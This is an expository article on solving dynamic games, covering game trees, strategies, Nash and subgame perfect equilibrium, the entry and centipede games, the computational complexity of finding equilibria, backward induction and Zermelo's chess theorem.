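# Solving dynamic games with Nash equilibrium, subgame perfection and common knowledge

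## What a dynamic game is and what counts as solving it

Game theory studies situations in which several people make decisions and the result for each depends on what all of them do. In a dynamic game, the decisions unfold over time, so players can respond to what others did earlier. Examples include chess, wage bargaining, a hand of poker, and one firm's entry into another firm's market. In a static game, everyone chooses once, without seeing what the others choose.

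John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory with their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. John Nash defined Nash equilibrium in 1950, and Harold Kuhn developed the modern way of describing games as trees in 1953. In 1965 Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfect equilibrium, which adapts Nash equilibrium to dynamic games. Nash and Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Harsanyi.

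### The game tree

A dynamic game is usually represented in *extensive form*, as a tree that starts at the root. At each decision node, one player moves, and the branches leaving the node are the actions available to that player. Each path through the tree ends at a terminal node, which gives a numerical payoff for each player. Only one path leads from the root to any given node, so anyone who knows the node knows everything that has happened so far.

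A small example is the *entry game*. A firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant chooses Out, the game ends with payoffs (0,2), where the first number is the entrant's payoff and the second is the incumbent's. If it chooses In, the incumbent either fights a price war, which gives (-1,-1), or shares the market, which gives (1,1).

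In the *centipede game*, two players, Ann and Bob, take turns either stopping the game or passing. Ann has moves 1 and 3, and Bob has moves 2 and 4. If nobody stops, the game ends after move 4.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Both pass throughout | 6 | 5 |

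Both players do better if they always pass than if Ann stops at move 1. But a player who passes gets less than by stopping if the other player stops at the next move. Ann would get 1 instead of 2 by passing at move 1, and Bob would get 3 instead of 4 by passing at move 2.

Some games also contain *chance moves*, such as the deal of the cards in poker. At a chance node, a fictional player, often called Nature, picks a branch with known probabilities. Neither the entry game nor the centipede game has a chance move.

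### Payoffs are not money

The numbers at the ends of a tree are utilities. They represent how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, and need not match the amount of money the player receives. Bonanno, in *Game Theory* (2015), gives the example of two business partners, Amy and Beth, who are dividing assets of $100,000. Amy can offer Beth either half or 30 percent. If Beth refuses, they go to court, and after legal fees Amy ends up with $40,000 and Beth with $20,000. If Beth cares only about her own money, she will take $30,000 over $20,000, so Amy does best to offer 30 percent. But if Beth thinks that only an equal split is fair and is willing to lose $10,000 to make the point, Amy does best to offer half. The tree and the sums of money are the same in both cases, but the games are different because Beth ranks the outcomes differently. Bonanno calls a tree with material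 outcomes a game-frame, which becomes a game only when each player's ranking of the outcomes is added.

A ranking of outcomes is enough for some purposes, but the size of the gaps between payoffs also matters when there are chance moves or when players are unsure what the others will do. The standard method, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is to scale the utilities so that a player ranks gambles by their expected utility. The entrant's payoffs of -1, 0 and 1 therefore mean that it is indifferent between staying out and a fifty-fifty gamble between a price war and a shared market, because ½ × (-1) + ½ × 1 = 0.

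No such claim holds across players. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that standard theory does not use comparisons between one player's utility and another's. A player who reasons by the theory never adds up the two players' payoffs in the centipede, although people often describe it as a game in which the total payoff grows, and the sums in the table do rise from 3 to 11. Ann compares her own payoffs and uses Bob's only to work out what Bob will do.

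### What the players see and remember

A player may have to move without knowing everything that has happened. An *information set* is a set of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. All the nodes in an information set belong to the same player and offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell them apart.

Information sets also let us draw simultaneous moves. *Sequential Games* (2026), part of a textbook from Bocconi University, gives an example in which Ann first decides whether to play a coordination game with Bob. If she does, each of them picks one of two activities without seeing the other's pick. The traditional drawing has Ann pick first and Bob second, and places Bob's two nodes, one for each of Ann's picks, in a single information set. This means Bob doesn't know Ann's pick when he makes his own, just as if they had moved at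 the same time.

A game has *perfect information* if every information set is a single node, so that each player sees all earlier moves. The entry game and the centipede game have perfect information, but poker does not because players hold hidden cards. Perfect information is easily confused with *complete information*, which means that the rules and everybody's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Perfect information also depends on memory. Two friends playing chess both see the position, but they share knowledge of the whole history only if both remember it and each can rely on the other to remember it. *Sequential Games* notes that a written record of the moves removes this problem at tournaments.

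*Perfect recall* is a weaker condition, under which players never forget their own past moves or anything they once knew. Kuhn proved that with perfect recall, choosing the best plan at the start of a game is equivalent to waiting and choosing the best action at each node.

Without perfect recall they can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) retells a well-known example, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absent-minded driver. A man in a bar has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he drives past both he reaches a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows he won't remember whether he has already passed one. If he plans to exit, he will leave at the first exit and get 0, so the best plan (ignoring plans that involve tossing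 a coin) is to keep driving and get 1. But suppose that when he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, so he wants to abandon the plan. Game theorists still disagree about what has gone wrong, and they normally avoid the problem by assuming perfect recall. A game with perfect information automatically has perfect recall.

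### Why a strategy covers moves that never happen

A player's *strategy* specifies one action at every information set where that player might have to move. Ann has two decision nodes in the centipede game and two actions at each, so she has 2 × 2 = 4 strategies: stop-stop, stop-pass, pass-stop and pass-pass. Bob also has four. A *strategy profile* contains one strategy for each player, and if there are no chance moves, it determines a single path through the tree. The centipede game has sixteen strategy profiles but only five possible endings.

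Stop-stop and stop-pass are different strategies, even though Ann ends the game at move 1 under both and never reaches move 3. Apt and Simon, in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), call the notion of a strategy "overdefined" for this reason. They also describe *reduced strategies*, which leave out any move that the player's own earlier moves have ruled out. Ann has three: stop at once, pass and then stop, and pass twice.

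Bonanno offers several justifications for keeping the longer list. A cautious player may want a plan that covers her own mistakes, or she may be writing instructions for an agent who could make mistakes in carrying them out. The strategy may also be the other player's belief about what she would do, rather than her own plan. Appealing to mistakes is a little awkward in a theory that assumes fully rational players. Interpreting strategies as beliefs fits much better with how the theory actually uses them.

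In one profile, for example, both players stop at every move. Play ends at move 1, so the other three nodes are *off-path*, meaning that nobody reaches them if everyone follows the profile. Ann stops because she gets 2, whereas she would get 1 if she passed and Bob stopped. Her choice therefore depends on what Bob would do at move 2, even though play never gets there. His choice there depends on what Ann would do at move 3. If she would stop, he does better to stop at move 2 and get 4 rather than 3. If she would pass, he does better to pass and then stop at move 4, which gives him 6.

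If Ann's strategy is stop-pass instead of stop-stop, her visible behaviour is the same, but Bob no longer has a reason to stop at move 2. If Bob would pass at move 2, Ann has no reason to stop at move 1, since she could pass and collect 4 at move 3. The case for stopping at move 1 therefore depends on what Ann would do at move 3, even though her plan keeps the game from getting there.

The entry game has the same feature in a simpler form. Suppose that the incumbent's strategy is Fight and the entrant stays out. The incumbent never moves, and yet its strategy decides the matter, because In would give the entrant -1 rather than 0. If the incumbent's strategy were Share, In would give 1 and the entrant would go in. (Whether the entrant ought to believe in the price war is a separate question.)

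In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), Rubinstein concluded from cases like these that the textbook description of a strategy as a plan of action does not match how theorists use the word. In his view, an equilibrium strategy describes both the plan and the considerations that make it optimal. This seems right for the centipede game, where the "stop" at move 3 is part of the reason Ann stops at move 1, even though it is not part of what she intends to do.

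### Computing, advising and predicting

*A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) describes a game as specifying what the players can do and what they want, but not what they actually do. A solution is a systematic description of the outcomes that may emerge. People use "solve" to mean at least three different things for dynamic games, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

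Solving a game can be pure computation. Given the tree and the payoffs, one finds a strategy profile that meets some definition or, in a game of pure conflict, the value that each side can secure. The answer is a mathematical fact and would hold even if nobody ever played the game. Bonanno distinguishes the solution, which is the whole profile including off-path actions, from the outcome, which is only the sequence of moves that the players make. The centipede profile above contains four instructions to stop, but the players carry out only one of them.

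Osborne and Rubinstein observe that an algorithm for solving chess exists. It would give each player a strategy that secures at least the equilibrium result, whatever the opponent does. In that sense chess is trivial for ideally rational players. But nobody had been able to run the algorithm when they wrote, and they doubted that a human could carry out a winning strategy even if somebody found one. The model leaves out the players' abilities, which decide most real games.

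Solving can also mean advising a player. In chess, a computed strategy would be safe advice because its guarantee holds against any opponent. In the centipede game, stopping at once guarantees Ann 2, but whether that is the best she can do depends on Bob. Let *p* be the probability Ann assigns to Bob's passing at move 2. If she passes at move 1 and plans to stop at move 3, she expects 4*p* + 1 × (1 - *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, which is more than 2 whenever *p* is above one third. An adviser who tells Ann to stop at once is therefore assuming that *p* is at most one third, and needs grounds for that assumption.

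Finally, solving a game can mean predicting what people will do. Predictions have to be tested against evidence, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there is little sense in testing advice empirically, because advice can be sound even if nobody follows it. Rubinstein, however, regards game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, and explicitly not as an attempt to predict behaviour.

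The standard answer to all three tasks is an equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player gains by changing only their own strategy. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own, including parts that play never reaches. In small games with perfect information, the usual way to find one is backward induction, which settles the last decisions first and works back to the start. In the entry game, this leads the entrant to go in and the incumbent to share, with payoffs of (1,1). In the centipede game, both players stop wherever they have the move, so Ann ends the game at once and they get (2,1), although passing throughout would have given (6,5).

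The usual justification assumes that the players are rational, that they know the game, and that both of these facts are common knowledge. A rational player here is one who maximises his or her own expected payoff. Apt and Simon state this as the basic assumption of their subject, and Cristina Bicchieri's *Counterfactuals, Belief Changes, and Equilibrium Refinements* (1993) describes it as the usual one.

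Osborne and Rubinstein describe another interpretation of a solution, as a steady state. The players have met the same kind of situation many times and know from experience how others behave, so they need not deduce anything from each other's rationality. This assumption is more modest, and natural for many static games, but it fits the centipede game less well. If Ann always stops at move 1, nobody ever sees what Bob does at move 2, so Ann cannot learn from experience the one thing her decision depends on.

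## Finding Nash equilibria and spotting empty threats

The usual way to find the Nash equilibria of a small dynamic game is to turn its tree into a table, called the *normal form* of the game. The rows list every strategy of one player, and the columns list every strategy of the other. Each cell shows the payoffs at the ending that its pair of strategies leads to, or the average payoffs if the game has chance moves.

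In the entry game each firm has one decision node, and so two strategies. The entrant picks the row and its payoff comes first.

| | Fight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Out | **0**, **2** | 0, **2** |
| In | -1, -1 | **1**, **1** |

The next step is to mark best responses, here in bold. If the incumbent's strategy is Fight, the entrant prefers 0 to -1, so its 0 is bold in that column. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it had planned, so both of its payoffs in the top row are bold. A cell with two bold numbers is a Nash equilibrium, because neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. The entry game has two such cells, (In, Share) and (Out, Fight).

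### Mixed strategies and Nash's theorem

Some tables have no cell with two bold numbers. Suppose Ann hides a coin in the left or right box, and Bob opens one without seeing which she chose. She pays him 3 if he finds the coin on the left, 1 if he finds it on the right, and nothing if he doesn't find it. Bob wants to open the box with the coin and Ann wants him to open the other one, so for every pair of choices, one of them would rather have chosen differently.

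They can still reach an equilibrium by randomising. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each of a player's strategies, and a *pure strategy* is one that the player uses for certain. Let *q* be the probability that Bob opens the left box. Ann expects to lose 3*q* if she hides the coin on the left and 1 - *q* if she hides it on the right. If one of these were smaller, she would always use that box, and Bob would always open it. So in equilibrium they are equal, which makes *q* = ¼. The same calculation from Bob's side shows that Ann hides the coin on the left with probability ¼. Bob opens the more lucrative box only a quarter of the time because his probabilities have to make Ann indifferent between the two boxes.

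For larger tables, one guesses which strategies each player uses with positive probability, solves for the probabilities that make those strategies equally good, and checks that no unused strategy would give a higher payoff.

Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, state the general definition for trees. Write σ for a profile of mixed strategies, σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player *i*, and Uᵢ for player *i*'s expected payoff. The profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if

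Uᵢ(σ) ≥ Uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every pure strategy sᵢ of that player.

Checking pure strategies is enough, because a mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of its pure strategies, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Uᵢ is the sum of the player's payoffs at each ending, each multiplied by the probability that play gets there. Players could also randomise separately at each decision instead of picking a whole plan at random. Another theorem of Kuhn's shows that the two methods are equivalent under perfect recall.

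In the inequality, only one player's strategy changes at a time. This reflects the assumption, stated by Nash (1951) in *Non-Cooperative Games*, that each participant acts independently and nobody forms coalitions. A profile can therefore be an equilibrium even if both players would gain by changing strategies together.

Every finite game has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed, as Nash (1950) proved in the two-page paper *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. One profile *counters* another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the others' strategies in the second, so an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. Nash matched each profile with the set of all profiles that counter it and applied Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some profile belongs to its own set of counters if three conditions hold. First, the space of profiles must be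 closed, bounded and convex, as it is when profiles are lists of probabilities. Second, each set of counters must be non-empty and convex. It is non-empty because every player always has a best response, and convex because any blend of two best responses is also a best response. Third, the graph of the matching must be closed, meaning that if a sequence of profiles and a sequence of their counters both converge, the second limit counters the first. This follows from the continuity of expected payoffs.

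Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but doesn't show how to find it. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) point out that Nash's proof is nonconstructive and that the adjustment process in it does not converge to an equilibrium. They show that any adjustment process that meets a minimal set of requirements fails in the same way. This is a problem for interpreting equilibrium as a steady state, since players who keep adjusting to each other may never reach one.

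### All the equilibria of the entry game

Let *p* be the probability that the entrant goes in and *q* the probability that the incumbent's strategy is Fight. Each strategy profile is then a point (*p*, *q*) in a square, and the fixed points are where the two players' best-response curves meet.

The entrant gets 0 by staying out and expects -*q* + (1 - *q*) = 1 - 2*q* by entering, so it enters if *q* is below ½ and stays out if *q* is above ½. At ½ it is indifferent, so every value of *p* is a best response.

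The incumbent expects 2(1 - *p*) - *p* = 2 - 3*p* from Fight and 2(1 - *p*) + *p* = 2 - *p* from Share. Fight is worse by 2*p*, so the incumbent's only best response is to share if there is any chance of entry. If there is none, every value of *q* is a best response.

The curves meet at the point *p* = 1, *q* = 0, which is (In, Share). They also meet wherever *p* = 0 and *q* is between ½ and 1, inclusive. The entrant stays out in all of these other equilibria, including (Out, Fight), where *q* = 1, so a 50% chance of a price war is enough to deter it. At *q* = ½ the entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out, but it must stay out for the outcome to be an equilibrium, because any chance of entry would make the incumbent switch to sharing.

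### Why Nash's condition allows empty threats

In (Out, Fight), the entrant stays out because it expects a price war, and the incumbent gets 2, its best possible result. But if the entrant went in anyway, the incumbent would get -1 from fighting and 1 from sharing, so it would share. A threat is *empty*, or non-credible, if the player who makes it would not want to carry it out when the time came.

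Planning to fight rather than share lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by 2*p*, which is zero when *p* is 0. Nash's condition compares expected payoffs, and the price war has zero weight in them if the entrant stays out. The condition therefore doesn't distinguish empty threats from credible ones. (Out, Fight) is still an equilibrium if we replace the incumbent's -1 with -1,000, or with 1.5, which would make the incumbent really prefer to fight.

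In the table, Share gives the incumbent the same payoff as Fight if the entrant stays out and a higher payoff if it enters. Fight is therefore *weakly dominated*, which hints at the problem. Nash's definition allows weakly dominated strategies, but banning them would remove every equilibrium of this game in which the entrant stays out.

But the table also leaves out the order of moves. A different tree, in which the incumbent must choose a policy without seeing whether the entrant has gone in and can't revise it later, gives the same table. In that game, the incumbent never has to decide, after learning of an entry, whether to start a war it doesn't want. The threat is empty in the original game because the incumbent chooses after seeing the entry, which only the tree shows.

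To spot empty threats, we trace each equilibrium's path of play through the game tree and check whether the player at each decision node off that path would really choose what the strategy prescribes. In the entry game, only (In, Share) passes this check. Even an incumbent that plans to fight with probability ½ would do better to share for certain once the entrant is in. Subgame perfection builds this check into the definition of equilibrium.

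An empty threat can still work. An entrant that believes the threat of a price war stays out, so it never sees evidence that the threat was empty.

### The centipede game without subgame perfection

The argument for stopping at move 1 of the centipede game relies on choices at nodes that play never reaches. Subgame perfection requires those choices to be sensible. Nash equilibrium does not, but it gives the same outcome, so the outcome doesn't depend on subgame perfection. Here is the table with reduced strategies, where Ann picks the row.

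| | Bob stops at 2 | Bob passes, then stops at 4 | Bob passes twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at 1 | **2**, **1** | 2, **1** | 2, **1** |
| Ann passes, then stops at 3 | 1, **4** | **4**, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Ann passes twice | 1, 4 | 3, **6** | **6**, 5 |

Only the top left cell has two bold numbers. That cell becomes four if the table lists full strategies, because Ann's plan for move 3 and Bob's plan for move 4 can each be stop or pass. The game therefore has four pure Nash equilibria, and Ann stops at once in all of them.

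Play also ends at move 1 in every mixed-strategy equilibrium. Suppose instead that Ann passes at move 1 with positive probability, and look at the last decision node that play reaches with positive probability. The player there must stop for certain. If the node is move 4, this is because Bob prefers 6 to 5. If it is an earlier move, passing would take play to a later node, and we have assumed that play never gets that far. But stopping gives the player who moves just before a higher payoff than passing to someone who is certain to stop. That player would therefore also stop for certain, and play would never reach the last node, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for a centipede with a hundred moves, provided the payoffs follow the same pattern.

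In a Nash equilibrium, Bob's plan off the equilibrium path can vary as long as Ann still does best to stop at once. He may plan to pass at move 2 with probability up to one third if he would stop at move 4 with probability at least two thirds. If he would certainly pass at move 4, the limit falls to one fifth, because Ann could then get 6 by passing twice.

Dropping subgame perfection therefore changes what can happen in the entry game but not in the centipede. Anyone who thinks Ann should pass has to question something more basic, such as the assumption that she and Bob are in equilibrium at all. Ann should pass if she thinks Bob is likely enough to pass too, but that belief isn't correct in any equilibrium.

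### What the method costs

The table can be far larger than the tree. Suppose Ann picks one of ten offers, and Bob sees her pick and answers yes or no. The tree has only 20 endings. But each of Bob's strategies must specify an answer to every offer, so he has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies and the table has 10,240 cells. With twenty offers, he would have more than a million strategies. Using reduced strategies doesn't make the table smaller here, because none of Bob's answers rules out another of his decision nodes.

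Two-player games with perfect recall have a more compact description, the *sequence form*, which assigns probabilities to sequences of a player's own moves instead of to whole strategies. In the ten-offer game, Bob has 20 one-move sequences, two for each offer, and the number of sequences grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when you have the table. If a player has 1,024 strategies, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ - 1 possible sets of them to try, a number with more than 300 digits. Better algorithms exist, but nobody has found one that is fast on every two-player table, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts that Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved the problem is *PPAD-complete*, which may explain why no fast algorithm has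 been found.

PPAD is a class of search problems that Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Its defining problem involves a huge set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of a path, which must exist because the set is finite. A short program computes the neighbours of any point, but the number of points can be exponential in the program's length, so following the arrows may take far too long. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player tables, searches for equilibria in much this way. For tables without certain kinds of ties, *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) describes the algorithm's underlying graph as a collection of paths and loops.

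"Complete" means that one can quickly translate every problem in PPAD into finding a Nash equilibrium, so a fast algorithm for finding equilibria would give a fast way to solve them all. According to Cheval and colleagues, the sequence form shows that finding an equilibrium in two-player game trees with perfect recall is also in PPAD.

This differs from NP-completeness, which applies to questions that may have the answer no. Nash's theorem ensures that an equilibrium always exists, so asking whether there is one is trivial. However, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, report that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player table has an equilibrium whose total payoff exceeds a given figure. With three or more players, even writing down an exact equilibrium can be hard, because the equations for the probabilities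 involve products of unknowns, and some games with whole-number payoffs have only irrational equilibria.

PPAD-completeness is strong evidence, but not proof, that equilibria are hard to find. If P = NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then equilibria are easy to find. A proof that they are hard to find would therefore settle P versus NP, which was still open in December 2026 according to the blog Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). AI produced many proofs that year, including the solutions to 372 major open problems that OpenAI released in October, but Fortnow (2026) remarked in *Open No More* that none of OpenAI's solutions brought P versus NP any closer. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites 2022 work that ties the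 hardness of PPAD to two standard cryptographic assumptions, which is indirect evidence that equilibria are hard to find.

One could settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than some small amount by deviating. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for two-player tables that lowers this amount from the previous best of one third to about 0.31, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. That is a real advance in a difficult area, but 0.31 is a loose standard for predicting play. In the centipede game, if both players always pass, Ann can't gain by deviating, and Bob can gain only 1, by stopping at move 4. Payoffs there run from 1 to 6, so his scaled gain is 0.2. Always passing therefore counts as an approximate equilibrium by this standard, although Ann stops at move 1 in every exact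 equilibrium.

Fast algorithms probably can't find much better approximations. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Aviad Rubinstein that no fast algorithm can get the error below some fixed level, even for two players, if the path-following problem behind PPAD takes close to exponential time. In 2026, AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a similar assumption about logical satisfiability. But their algorithms save only modest factors in the exponent, and Deng and colleagues note that the PPAD assumption already allows for savings of that size.

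These obstacles apply to games in general, but linear programming quickly finds an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. A game with perfect information can be solved without building the table, because backward induction works on the tree itself and looks at each branch only once.

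## Solving a game by working back from its last moves

Backward induction applies to games with perfect information that are finite, so that play has to end after some fixed number of moves. It gives every node a list of payoffs, one for each player, starting at the ends of the tree:

1. At a terminal node, write down the payoffs of that ending.
2. Find a decision node whose successors all have payoffs. Record the action that gives the player who moves there the highest payoff, and copy everyone's payoffs from that successor to the node.
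3. At a chance node, write down the average of the successors' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Repeat until the root has payoffs.

The recorded actions give each player a complete strategy, and the payoffs at the root are what the players get by following it.

In the entry game, we have to start at the incumbent's node, because both of its successors are endings. The incumbent gets -1 from fighting and 1 from sharing, so we record Share and give the node the payoffs (1,1). The entrant then compares 0 from staying out with 1 from going in, so we record In.

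The centipede game takes four steps, starting with Bob's choice at move 4.

| Node | Payoffs from stopping | Payoffs from passing | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 4 (Bob) | 3, **6** | 6, 5 | Stop |
| Move 3 (Ann) | **4**, 3 | 3, 6 | Stop |
| Move 2 (Bob) | 1, **4** | 4, 3 | Stop |
| Move 1 (Ann) | **2**, 1 | 1, 4 | Stop |

The payoffs from passing in each row are the payoffs from stopping in the row above, except at move 4, where passing ends the game. Ann stops at move 3, for example, because passing would let Bob stop at move 4, which would give her 3 instead of 4. The ending (6,5), which both players prefer to (2,1), drops out at the first step because Bob prefers 6 to 5, and no later step can bring it back. (Whether rational players would really behave like this is a separate question, since the step for move 2 imagines that Ann has already passed.)

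### Why this gives an equilibrium in every subgame

In a game with perfect information, each decision node starts a *subgame*, which contains that node and everything after it. Kuhn proved in 1953 that every finite game with perfect information has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Backward induction finds one that is subgame perfect, meaning that it is also an equilibrium in every subgame.

The proof is by induction on the length of a subgame, which is the largest number of moves that can remain in it. If only one move remains, the player who makes it has picked the best action, so nobody can gain by deviating. Now take a longer subgame that starts at a node *h*, where player *i* moves and the recorded action is *a*, and suppose that the recorded actions form an equilibrium in every shorter subgame.

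A player other than *i* has no choice to make at *h*. Play goes to the subgame after *a*, which is shorter, so by assumption that player can't gain there. Player *i* could choose another action *b* at *h* and perhaps change later moves too. But in the shorter subgame after *b*, player *i* can't get more than the payoff we wrote down at its first node, and that payoff is no higher than the one after *a*, so player *i* can't gain either. If *h* is a chance node, each player's payoff is an average of their payoffs in shorter subgames, and they can't improve any of those.

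The procedure compares only single actions, but the proof also rules out plans that change several moves at once. For example, we don't need to check separately whether Ann should pass at both of her moves in the centipede, because passing at move 3 is already a mistake in the subgame that starts there.

In a generic game without chance moves, the subgame perfect equilibrium is also unique. Suppose that every shorter subgame has only one such equilibrium. Then each action at *h* leads to a single ending, and different actions lead to different endings. Player *i* gets a different payoff at each ending, so exactly one action is best and the player has no reason to randomise. With chance moves, two actions can tie even if every ending gives a different payoff, because 2 for certain is worth the same as an equal chance of 1 and 3.

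The game may still have other Nash equilibria, such as (Out, Fight) in the entry game, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge is wrong to treat the backward induction solution as the only Nash equilibrium. Even in the centipede game, where all Nash equilibria have the same outcome, only one of the four pure equilibria is subgame perfect.

### What happens when a player is indifferent

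If two actions tie for best, step 2 allows either, and the choice can matter a great deal to the other players. Suppose a price war in the entry game gives the incumbent 1 instead of -1, so that it is indifferent between fighting and sharing. If we record Share, the entrant goes in and the payoffs are (1,1). If we record Fight, the entrant stays out and the payoffs are (0,2). Both profiles are subgame perfect. The threat of a price war is now credible, because the incumbent would lose nothing by carrying it out. The incumbent is better off in the second solution, because the entrant expects a fight and stays out.

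One could find every solution by running the procedure once for each way of breaking the ties, but with many ties there are too many combinations. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, gives a recursion that carries back the whole set of solution outcomes instead. Let E(*h*) be the set of endings that pure backward induction solutions can produce in the subgame at *h*, and let *ha* be the node that follows action *a*. At an ending *z*, the set E(*z*) contains only *z*. At a node where player *i* moves, first compute a threshold:

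β(*h*) = the maximum, over actions *a*, of the minimum of uᵢ(*z*) over all *z* in E(*ha*).

E(*h*) then consists of every ending *z* that belongs to some E(*ha*) and satisfies uᵢ(*z*) ≥ β(*h*).

The minimum appears because a solution can include any way of breaking ties after the actions that player *i* doesn't choose. To test whether a solution can lead to an ending *z*, we can assume that after every other action the later players break ties in the way that is worst for player *i*. If *z* is at least as good for player *i* as the best of these worst cases, the action that leads to *z* is optimal. If *z* is worse, player *i* has a better action however the later players break ties, so no solution leads to *z*.

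In the modified entry game, the set of payoff pairs after In contains (-1,1) and (1,1). The entrant gets 0 from Out and at worst -1 from In, so the threshold is 0. The recursion keeps (0,2) and (1,1) but drops (-1,1), because an entrant who expected a fight would stay out.

One of Seven's examples shows why we need to track whole solutions, not just individual moves. It is a stop-or-pass game like the centipede, but with different payoffs. In the table, Ann's payoff comes first, and the last column lists the endings that survive the recursion at each node.

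| Node | Payoffs from stopping | Threshold for the mover | Surviving endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 4 (Bob) | 0, 3 | 3 | (0,3), (3,3) |
| Move 3 (Ann) | 2, 1 | 2 | (2,1), (3,3) |
| Move 2 (Bob) | 3, 2 | 2 | (3,2), (3,3) |
| Move 1 (Ann) | 2.5, 0 | 3 | (3,2), (3,3) |

If both players pass at every move, each gets 3, so Bob is indifferent between stopping and passing at move 4. The game therefore has two solutions. In one, Ann passes at move 1 and both players would stop at every later move. In the other, both players pass at every move. Ann gets 3 in both solutions.

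At each of moves 2, 3 and 4, the player stops in one solution and passes in the other. If Ann thinks the players might mix moves from the two solutions, she has to worry that everyone will pass until Bob stops at move 4, leaving her with 0. A cautious Ann would then stop at once and take 2.5, although she does not do so in any solution. Seven examines this kind of caution as an alternative to ordinary backward induction.

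The recursion covers only pure strategies. If players can randomise, a single tie can create infinitely many subgame perfect equilibria. In the modified entry game, the entrant goes in whenever the incumbent's probability of fighting is below one half, and each such probability gives a different equilibrium.

### Games of pure conflict

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so each node needs only one number. Call the players White and Black, as in chess, and let V(*h*) be White's payoff from the node *h* onwards. Without chance moves, backward induction becomes

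V(*h*) = the maximum of V(*ha*) over actions *a* if White moves at *h*, and the minimum if Black does.

This is the *minimax* procedure. Here, whenever one player is indifferent between two outcomes, the other is too, so the value at the root is the same however we break ties.

If we score a win for White as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1, the root of a finite version of chess must have one of these three values. Either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Many textbooks call this Zermelo's theorem, after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Others use that name for Kuhn's more general theorem, or credit Zermelo with inventing backward induction. Schwalbe and Walker translated the paper into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and found that most of these descriptions are at least partly wrong.

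Zermelo considered two-player games with opposed interests, no chance moves and a finite number of positions. He allowed play to go on forever, which he counted as a draw, so a game might have no last move from which to start backward induction. Instead, he defined one set of continuations that let White win however Black plays, and a second set that let White put off losing forever. If the first set is not empty, White can force a win. If the first is empty but the second is not, White can still force a draw. If both are empty, Black can force a win. One of these three cases must hold for the starting position in chess, but Zermelo left open which one.

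Zermelo was more interested in how long it takes to force a win. He claimed that White, in a winning position, never needs more moves than there are positions in the game. If a win took longer, some position would occur twice, and White could have won sooner by playing the first time as it did the second. In 1927 Dénes König pointed out that this argument assumes Black would also play the same way both times. Zermelo supplied a new proof in an appendix to König's paper. László Kalmár then showed that the original idea could be made to work, even for games with infinitely many positions.

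According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and Kuhn was the first to connect Zermelo with induction. (Arthur Cayley had already used the method in 1875 for a problem with a single decision maker.) Zermelo's paper doesn't cover games with several players whose interests partly coincide. He also didn't prove that the first player can't lose, although one history of game theory says he did. His analysis allows for the first player losing, since both of White's sets may be empty.

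### The cost of a full search

Backward induction takes time proportional to the size of the game tree, which is usually enormous. If each position allows *w* moves and the game lasts *d* moves, the tree has *w*ᵈ endings. Chess positions allow about 35 moves on average, so looking nine moves ahead (counting each player's moves separately) means about 35⁹, or 79 trillion, endings, and each further move multiplies that by about 35.

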